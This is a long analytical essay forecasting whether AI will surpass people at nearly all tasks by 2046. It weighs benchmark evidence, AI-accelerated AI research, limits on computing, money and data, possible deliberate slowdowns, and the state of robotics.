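Only the last row measures whether AI surpasses people, and it uses an average worker as the standard rather than a good one. The figures in the middle column include small and old models, so they understate what the best models could do. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable answers rose from 60% in spring 2024 to 70% in summer 2025.

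The study's most surprising finding is that a task ten times longer was only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to get a usable answer. Length matters much more for METR's software tasks, where success on the curve described earlier falls from 80% for 3.1-hour tasks to 50% for 16-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI will improve gradually across most kinds of work instead of suddenly taking over one group of tasks after another.

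A flat curve also makes doubling times look dramatic. Mertens and colleagues measure success in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rise from 60% to 70% is a gain of 0.44 on this scale, while doubling the length of a task costs only about 0.081. So

0.44 ÷ 0.081 ≈ 5.4 doublings in 15 months, or one every 2.8 months

This is close to the 2.7 months they report and nominally faster than METR's recent four months, but it reflects an improvement of ten percentage points in 15 months. Their other measure, the failure rate, is easier to interpret. It halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so falling from 30% in summer 2025 to 1% would take 4.9 halvings and happen between 2036 and 2039. Mertens and colleagues call their projections an upper bound because they assume that progress won't slow. If it does slow, the date could slip by several years and still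 fall before the end of 2046.

That calculation covers only the tasks in the catalogue for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. Scores by job family ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. The study tested only the written parts of a repairer's job, such as working out a fault from a description, so these scores don't show that AI is better at repairs than at legal work. Each answer also got roughly one rating, from someone who didn't have to face the consequences of using it.

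Models are strongest in software. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, grades each AI-written change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it, a more practical standard than passing automatic tests. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November. To compare this with people, we would also need to know how often experienced programmers' first attempts pass the same test, which is surely less than 100% of the time. But models that solve every problem in a programming final evidently do less well at writing changes that somebody else will have to maintain.

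### Models that can prove but can't judge

The sharpest case of uneven ability is in research. *TASTE*, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, tests whether a model can pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

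GPT-6.2 Astra isn't the model that settled Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI has kept for internal use, though both come from the same company in the same autumn. The test is also small. With 92 pairs, pure guessing has a standard error of about five percentage points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 5.2%

A score of 60% is therefore less than two standard errors above chance, and a score slightly below 50% could easily be bad luck, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between 60% and 77% is more convincing, as is the fact that newer models showed no visible improvement while scores on almost everything else were rising.

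Unlike a proof, a research proposal can take years to judge, and even experts agree with one another only some of the time.

### From many tasks to almost all

The tasks at which AI has surpassed people are far from a random sample of all tasks, so a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be that most of the others will soon follow. In an invented example, a machine beats people at 270 of the 300 tasks that are easy to score and at 140 of the 700 that aren't, which is 41% of all 1,000 tasks. But researchers mostly publish comparisons on tasks they can score, so the machine's success rate in published comparisons would be close to 90%.

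The record favors tasks that are easy to score, for two reasons. Researchers measure what is easy to measure, and developers train models on tasks where a program can mark millions of attempts. If only the measuring were biased, machines might be just as good at the unmeasured tasks. The training bias counts more against the forecast because it makes them weaker at those tasks, and *TASTE* and the Remote Labor Index both suggest that this bias is real. TechSpot, reporting on the Navier–Stokes proof, also observed that the same approach is harder to apply where correctness is less clear, as in creative work and ethical questions. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility of models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

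Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, points out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the sign of dangerously advanced AI. A test that critics and enthusiasts chose beforehand is much better evidence than one a company picks after seeing the results. This weakens the objection that companies choose famous problems that happen to suit AI, although OpenAI's decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes fits that description. Yudkowsky concludes, in a passage thezvi quotes, that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test". This is a very large claim, but it doesn't cover tasks that nobody can definitely test.

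The boundary between the two kinds of task can move. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao thought it would be hard to train models on Olympiad-level proofs because "You can't hire enough humans to grade those", The Decoder reported. Proofs became easy to grade once models could write them in Lean. Other fields might change too if engineers build accurate simulators or AI graders that agree with experts. But an AI grader needs good judgment, and models that can't tell a promising research proposal from a poor one can't yet supply the scores needed to train models to do better research. Developers may have to pay people for those scores or wait to see whether the research succeeds, and both are slow.

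The less selective evidence also shows AI improving. Mertens and colleagues took their tasks from a general list of jobs, and the best models improved on both short and long tasks. Professional forecasters' lead over AI disappeared even though forecasts take months to score. The induction is therefore a reasonably good argument that AI will surpass people at *most* cognitive tasks by 2046. Extending it to *almost all* requires evidence about the tasks where AI is weakest, and a growing list of victories provides little of that.

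Measures of breadth are meant to fill this gap. *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten equally weighted broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, general knowledge, vision and long-term memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored essentially zero on storing new long-term memories, which people do throughout the working day.

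Adding up the scores hides such gaps. A model with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score 90%, but if the missing ability were long-term memory, the model could not learn a job while doing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition avoids this problem because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and a single failure rules a system out.

How hard this is depends on whether occupations fall together or separately. Suppose there are 100 of them and AI has a 99% chance of passing each one by some date. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of passing all of them would be

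0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If they all depended on the same few abilities, it would be close to 99%. With Deep Blue and AlphaGo, outcomes were separate, because each victory needed its own machine. Today's models are much closer to the case of shared abilities. A way to give them lasting memory would help in every one of those occupations, and until somebody finds one, the lack of it could hold them back in most.

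## Whether the pace of progress can last

AI still has to gain abilities such as lasting memory before it can outperform people at almost everything. Whether it gains them by 2046 depends largely on how long the present pace of progress continues. Companies have kept up that pace by multiplying their inputs every year, which they can't do forever. But AI now does some of the research itself, and that could keep progress going when other inputs run short.

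### The inputs to progress

Developers need computing power both to train a model and to run it. A larger training run can adjust more connections and cover more data. After training, more computing power lets the model write out a longer chain of thought, or lets many copies work on one problem, as OpenAI's agents did on Navier–Stokes. Researchers prepare the training data and find better algorithms, which get the same result with less computing power.

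Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected estimates of how fast these inputs are growing but found hardly any for data.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing for training notable models | 4–5 times, since 2010 |
| Computing capacity of the world's AI chips | 3.3 times |
| Staff at the leading companies | 2–3 times, 2023–2025 |
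| Efficiency of algorithms for the first stage of training (pretraining) | About 3 times |
| Efficiency of all training algorithms together | 3.5 to 10 times |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost under $3 million to train in two years.

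Outsiders can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much models have improved, subtract what extra computing would explain and credit the rest to algorithms. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Outsiders who relied on those estimates probably credited too little of the improvement to algorithms. Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains.

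Chips remain important because researchers need them to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones, so some discoveries help only in bigger training runs. If computing stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow as well.

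### When AI improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an "intelligence explosion". That doesn't follow, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose AI has just become twice as efficient. The better AI adds to total research effort, but the next doubling also takes more effort than the last. So

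time for the next doubling = time for the last one × (growth in effort needed ÷ growth in research effort)

The table below uses invented numbers. It assumes that the first doubling takes a year, and that companies add no more staff or chips.

| | Progress speeds up | Progress fades |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling multiplies research effort by | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Each doubling multiplies the effort needed for the next by | 1.2 | 1.5 |
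| Length of the first five doublings, in months | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4, 29.3 |
| Time for all five | 40 months | 98 months |

In the first case, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within five years, so in practice some limit outside the formula would take over. In the second case, there are only eight doublings in twenty years, compared with twenty at a steady pace, even though AI is improving AI the whole time.

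In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) expresses the same comparison as a "reproduction number". If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If it is below 1, the effect dies away. Burtsev also shows that higher research productivity can speed up progress without changing whether the number is above or below 1. A lab whose AI has doubled its pace may therefore still be below 1.

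Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out which case applies now. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. In the past, tripling research effort has gone with tripling algorithmic efficiency, which adds about seven points. The loop sustains itself if those seven points in turn triple research effort, which means each point must raise effort by about 15%. The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that they became four times as productive with a model generation about 16 points above the one that accompanied the company's first coding agent. That is a gain of 9% per point, and the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

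The answer depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, the same tripling of effort buys almost 12 points, and the threshold drops:

ln 3 ÷ (6.5 × ln 6) ≈ 9.4%

(The 6.5 is the number of points gained when the logarithm of efficiency rises by one.) On that estimate, the loop is almost exactly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising, so a self-sustaining acceleration could begin soon, but nobody has measured any of these quantities well enough to say when.

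An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing in that part, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would speed up for a while, but further gains would then depend on people improving the other half.

### Evidence from inside the companies

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and was confident that faster growth in training computing wasn't the cause. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in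 the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

This was more than well-informed people had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

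Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The two numbers are more compatible than they look. Salaries came to about a third of the cost of developing a model in an older estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. By a standard economic rule, making researchers 12 times as productive would then raise total research effort by only

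12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3 times

because the experiments would still need as many chips as before.

Code output is another rough measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, and said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still implies that each researcher's effective output at least doubled, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree.

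AI still mostly assists with AI research rather than leading it. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and takes some part in over 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

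METR says its estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Progress also sped up suddenly in 2024, when AI did very little AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index began rising almost twice as fast in April of that year, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models. A new training method can double the pace of progress by itself, and its effect can run out.

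OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss show an even sharper change. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, measured here on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91 and the model that began producing major mathematical results at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for the first of these models to 47% for the third. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

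The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier period was so slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 had barely better pretraining than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. These data are good evidence that progress has not stalled, but much weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

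In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment. By 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. An index that a company has tracked for years is better evidence than a remark in an interview, though a great deal may have changed in those weeks.

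A small public experiment also suggests caution, because it shows how quickly the easy gains can run out. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and in 82 steps they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People had needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1%. However, the test dates from July and used weaker models than those METR later studied at Anthropic.

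Even before the recent evidence, researchers disagreed about where this leads. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in 2025, and 17 described the same path, from coding assistants to systems that do AI research independently. They disagreed about what would follow and how fast. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

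### What could run short

Without a self-sustaining loop, keeping up today's pace means continuing to multiply chips and staff, and money will limit that long before 2046. Suppose a dollar buys 35% more computing each year. Spending then has to grow about 2.4-fold a year for capacity to keep growing 3.3-fold. If AI computing takes half a percent of world output today (a round number for illustration), it would reach a tenth of world output in

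ln(10 ÷ 0.5) ÷ ln 2.4 ≈ 3.4 years

and all of it in about six. Starting from a share ten times smaller would add only two and a half years. Unless AI makes the whole economy grow extraordinarily fast, the present growth in computing has to slow by the early 2030s.

AI companies are not yet short of money. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times that of a year earlier. Growth had slowed to 47% a quarter, which still compounds to almost fivefold a year. Fortune, which reported these figures in November, also put the company's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Such commitments are affordable only if revenue keeps growing, but OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed in the two months to the end of November, according to The Wall Street Journal. If investors lose confidence, progress could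 slow years before further growth in spending becomes impossible.

Chip factories take years to build. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI already takes about half of available memory-chip capacity, Android Authority reported in December. If AI companies outbid every phone and computer maker for the rest, their supply would only double, which is less than one year of growth at the present pace requires. Power stations and grid connections are also slow to build, and neighbours often object. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend.

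A shortage of data could also limit progress. Developers have already trained on nearly all public text, yet OpenAI's pretraining loss fell fastest in 2026, so the shortage has not slowed the company so far. Reinforcement learning also supplies new data, though not easily for tasks that need judgment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress could accelerate on narrow, checkable tasks while a lack of data holds back other abilities. For a forecast about *almost all* tasks, a data shortage is a more serious problem than an electricity shortage, because it isn't clear that money can fix it.

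A slowdown in the early 2030s would leave a lot of progress still to come. Take today's pace as 4.5-fold growth in training computing and threefold growth in efficiency, or 13.5-fold together. Suppose it lasts until the end of 2031 and then falls to 1.4-fold and 1.5-fold, or 2.1-fold together. On a logarithmic scale the later pace is about 28% of the earlier one, so the twenty years to 2046 contain

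5 + (15 × 0.28) ≈ 9 years

of progress at today's pace. METR's task lengths need between five and six such years to reach a work-year, even at the slower, seven-month doubling time. At the much slower rate on OpenAI's own research tasks, reaching a work-year takes about twenty, and a slowdown of this kind would push it far beyond 2046.

### Slowing down on purpose

Governments or companies could also slow AI deliberately, which has become much more plausible. In September, Dario Amodei called for the leading labs to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI has since proposed common limits on pretraining loss that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better.

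Most of these proposals would delay AI by much less than a decade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and opposes a general pause. Even if a 90-day halt followed every year of progress, the twenty years would still contain 16 years of progress. Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but none of the three is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A halt lasting years would also need the agreement of both the United States and China, because either could otherwise carry on while the other waited. Neither country has signed November's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and the call sets no common risk limits.

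Most forecasts leave such interruptions out. The HLMI question is conditional on science continuing without major disruption. The AI Futures Project's dates and Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year are conditional on nobody slowing AI down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends asking forecasters how their dates would change under different policies and levels of investment, but the surveys converted to 2046 earlier did not ask this.

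A simple adjustment gives a rough answer. If progress stops completely for five years from now and then resumes where it left off, the chance by 2046 becomes what it would otherwise have been by 2041. For a ten-year halt, the relevant date is 2036. Drawing straight lines between the published points, and assuming that the latest HLMI curve has the same slope as the one from 2023, gives these figures:

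| Forecast | No halt | Five-year halt | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, occupations (2023) | 16% | 13% | 9% |
| Expert panel, experts | 33% | 24% | 15% |
| Expert panel, superforecasters | 38% | 29% | 20% |
| AI Impacts, tasks | 52–58% | 48% | 39% |
| Samotsvety | 57% | 49% | 41% |
| Metaculus | Slightly over 75% | 68% | 57% |

The question put to the panel had no condition about disruption, so the members may already have allowed for a halt. If they did, the adjustment counts the possibility of a halt twice.

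A ten-year halt would lower these forecasts by about 7 to 20 percentage points, enough to bring an even chance below 50%. It would matter much less to people who expect the event very soon, since a date of 2028 would become 2038, still within the twenty years. Erdil's median for full automation would move from 2040 to 2050, outside that period.

The plain chance also depends on how likely a halt is. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a five-year halt and a 10% chance of a ten-year one. Taking 55% as the chance of HLMI without a halt,

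(0.7 × 55%) + (0.2 × 48%) + (0.1 × 39%) ≈ 52%

so the possibility of a halt costs only three points. It would cost far more if a long halt were likely, and the odds used here are guesses.

A real halt would probably delay AI by less time than the halt itself lasted. A ban on large training runs, for example, might still allow factories to make chips and researchers to improve algorithms on a small scale, and the first models trained after the ban would benefit from both. The delay would be longer if governments also restricted chips and research, or if they kept renewing the ban.

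## Physical work, and the step from tasks to whole jobs

Most of the trends that forecasters extrapolate come from work done on a computer, but a forecast about almost every task also covers plumbing, nursing and cooking. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of surpassing people at nearly all cognitive work by 2046 and, if it does, robots have a 60% chance of doing the same for physical work. The chance of both is

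0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

so including hands-on work would turn a likely event into an unlikely one. Both 60% figures are made up, but they show how much depends on robots.

### How much work is physical

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts employees by occupation. In its 2023 figures, about 41% worked in nine groups of mainly hands-on jobs: food service, cleaning, farming, construction, repair, factory production, transport, healthcare support and personal care. People in these jobs also fill in forms and talk to customers, while nurses and shop assistants, who fall outside the nine groups, do plenty of physical work. If physical tasks take up 80% of the time in the nine groups and 15% elsewhere, their share of all working time is

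(0.41 × 0.80) + (0.59 × 0.15) ≈ 42%

Other reasonable guesses give anything from 30% to 52%, and the share is higher in countries where more people farm.

If 42% of American work is physical, as estimated, machines could surpass people at *most* of the country's work without robots, but they would have to do better at about 86% of the cognitive work (50 ÷ 58). Without robots they could not surpass people at *almost all* work, because cognitive work is only 58% of the total.

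### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was far easier to program a computer to play draughts like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* describes this as a paradox in which reasoning needs little computation but basic sensing and movement need a lot. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution, which has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years. People therefore grasp a cup without noticing how hard it is, whereas algebra is recent and feels difficult.

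The part about computation no longer fits the evidence. OpenAI needed about 10,000 agents to settle Navier–Stokes, while a small drone can inspect a mine shaft by itself. A lack of data better explains today's gap. Language models learned from text that people had already written for their own purposes. Nobody kept a similar record of movement and touch, and a video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard they squeezed.

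Developers therefore have to make the data. Typically they have a person steer a robot through a task hundreds of times and train a model on the recordings, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* describes the Chinese company Maniformer, which pays people about $12 for each usable hour of housework they do with its grippers. Maniformer has collected more than a million hours of real-world data since February 2026. By LeCun's count, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, so that is as much experience as 62 four-year-olds have had. At $12 an hour, a hundred million hours would cost $1.2 billion, which the largest AI companies could easily afford. Money is therefore more likely to fix this shortage than the shortage of data on good judgment.

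More recordings may also make up for missing senses. The designer of a set of robot challenges told Scientific American that he had expected turning a key to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did it with just cameras and more demonstrations, and he admitted he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. Still, the company's robots succeeded at his challenges only about 52% of the time on average, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robots' abilities for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026).

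### What robots can do

Robots are good at moving around and much worse at handling things. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Driving is the physical job that machines have come closest to taking over. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, though companies limit them to certain areas and sometimes have people monitor them. Thousands of driverless trucks haul material in remote mines.

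Robots handle objects reliably where a company controls the surroundings. Warehouse robots pick up and move varied items with over 99% success. In homes, Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. As of a review published in February, no robot had come close to assembling a piece of IKEA furniture. The main obstacle, according to the review, is that a robot trained on one lock or kitchen often can't cope with another.

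Google DeepMind's November trial took place in a controlled setting of this kind. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, worked on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), it picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each car needed. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

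DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the 96% refers to single brackets, a robot that handles 1,000 in a shift would make about 40 mistakes. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said closing the remaining 4% would be difficult (UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*).

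Success also varies greatly between tasks that look alike. In DeepMind's July tests of the previous version, a robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. DeepMind says the new version's success rates are 30% to 100% higher, depending on the task. Even if the 36% rate doubled, the robot would still fail to screw in a bulb more than a quarter of the time.

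General language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine models by having them write code to direct a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

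GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 runs. Forty of those successes came from four tasks that it never failed: walking past packages without moving them, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 runs. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts they put a total of five dishes in the dishwasher. Laurente-Ticong writes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. This is another example of Moravec's paradox, since GPT-6.2 Astra could add on an abacus but couldn't put laundry in a washing machine.

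### How fast robots are improving, and what they cost

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Robots would reach that standard on all the tasks in about ten months at the recent pace, or about seven years at the earlier pace, both well before 2046. But researchers chose these tasks because they seemed worth trying on a robot, so the benchmarks probably leave out much of what a plumber does.

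Speed and cost are further problems. The first version of Astra, released in September, had to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which new control tools raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five attempts in ten to ten in ten, and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to four. The AI processing still cost nearly $13 per attempt, and a person can do the same task in seconds.

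The robot itself is expensive too. Rivière and Denain price one leading humanoid at $130,000 and say robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. If such a robot worked 20 hours a day for three years, it would cost about $6 an hour, or between $18 and $59 for the work a person does in an hour. That is roughly the range of ordinary American wages, and it doesn't include electricity, repairs or supervision. To meet the HLMI standard, robots have to get faster or cheaper as well as more skilful.

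Experts disagree about how long this will take. After attending a leading robotics conference in Austin in November 2026, ChinaTalk reported that general-purpose robots were "still a long way off" and that roboticists disagreed about how to build them. One roboticist had said a year earlier that solving the robot's "brain" would be only about 20% of the way to having any real impact. The AI researchers who gave HLMI an even chance by 2042 were in effect also forecasting robots, but few of them are probably roboticists. The strongest reason to expect general-purpose robots within twenty years is that AI might surpass human engineers first and then help design them.

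### Twenty tasks in a row

A machine that can do each of a job's tasks may still be unable to do the job. Suppose a job has twenty linked tasks, each of which must go right, and a machine gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing the whole sequence is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

A worker who gets each task right 99% of the time completes the sequence 82% of the time, so a gap of four percentage points on each task becomes a gap of 46 points on the job. To complete 95% of the sequences, the machine would need to get each task right about 99.7% of the time.

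Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes a test of whole jobs, Robots' Last Exam, whose first results came out on 28 November. Its simulated workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café, come from the US government's catalogue of occupations. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate tasks, and 5 of 16 whole workflows when controlling free-floating grippers. None of the nine models finished any workflow when controlling a robot with a realistic body. If a workflow had five steps, each as hard as a separate task, the best model would complete about 6% of workflows, or one in sixteen, so a score of zero is not surprising.

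One objection is that a machine can check its work and try again. The table shows what happens to the twenty-task job if the machine gets one retry, with the same 95% chance of success, each time it notices an error.

| Share of errors the machine notices | Chance of completing all twenty tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 59% |
| Nine in ten | 86% |
| All | 95% |

Evidence from written work supports this reply. If success multiplied from step to step, a 60% success rate would fall to under 1% on a task with ten times as many steps. Mertens and colleagues found a far smaller drop, and in about half of job families length made no statistically detectable difference. Retrying works less well with physical objects, because a failed attempt can do damage that a second attempt can't undo. When Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, seven of the nine still broke it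 at least once.

The twenty-task example is also a weaker objection to the forecast than it first appears. A machine that was more reliable than people at each of the twenty tasks would be more reliable at the whole sequence. The example is a good argument against treating 95% reliability as good enough, but it counts against a machine that surpasses people at every task only if the list of tasks is incomplete.

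### What a list of tasks leaves out

Task lists are usually incomplete because much of what workers know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't fully explain it. An experienced electrician may sense that the wiring in an old house is wrong before working out why. Tacit knowledge was a serious barrier to automation when programmers had to write down every rule, but it is a smaller one now because models can learn from examples. It remains a problem where nobody has recorded the examples, as with most manual trades and with what an employee knows about a particular company.

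Some jobs also require a person to take responsibility. A hospital needs someone to answer for a patient's treatment, and a machine can't lose its licence or go to prison. This requirement doesn't protect every such job, because one person can answer for the work of many machines. If an engineer signs off the work of fifty machines that each replace a colleague, only one of the original 51 jobs remains.

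Customers may prefer a person to a machine. People still pay to watch humans play chess, long after computers became better at it. Many parents would probably want a human nursery teacher even if a machine taught better. The AI Impacts survey excludes such work from its questions, so these preferences could keep millions of people employed without making the forecast wrong. Some of the 56-year gap between the survey's dates for all tasks and for all occupations may be due to respondents overlooking that exclusion.

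Companies can also change the job to suit the machine. Amazon's Vulcan robot works in an area without people and requests help with items it can't handle. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest distribution centre with robots. A dishwasher cleans plates differently from a person, but someone still has to load it, which the models in the simulated kitchen couldn't do. This approach suits factories and warehouses much better than homes or building sites, where the surroundings keep changing.

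### What economists expect

Economists expect AI to change employment much less than you would predict by counting automated tasks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports what five groups expected: academic economists, staff at AI companies, researchers on AI policy, forecasters with very accurate records, and ordinary members of the public. They gave their answers between the middle of October 2025 and the end of the following February, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year in the United States. Governments and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. The respondents expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall slightly, by about as much as population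 trends would cause anyway.

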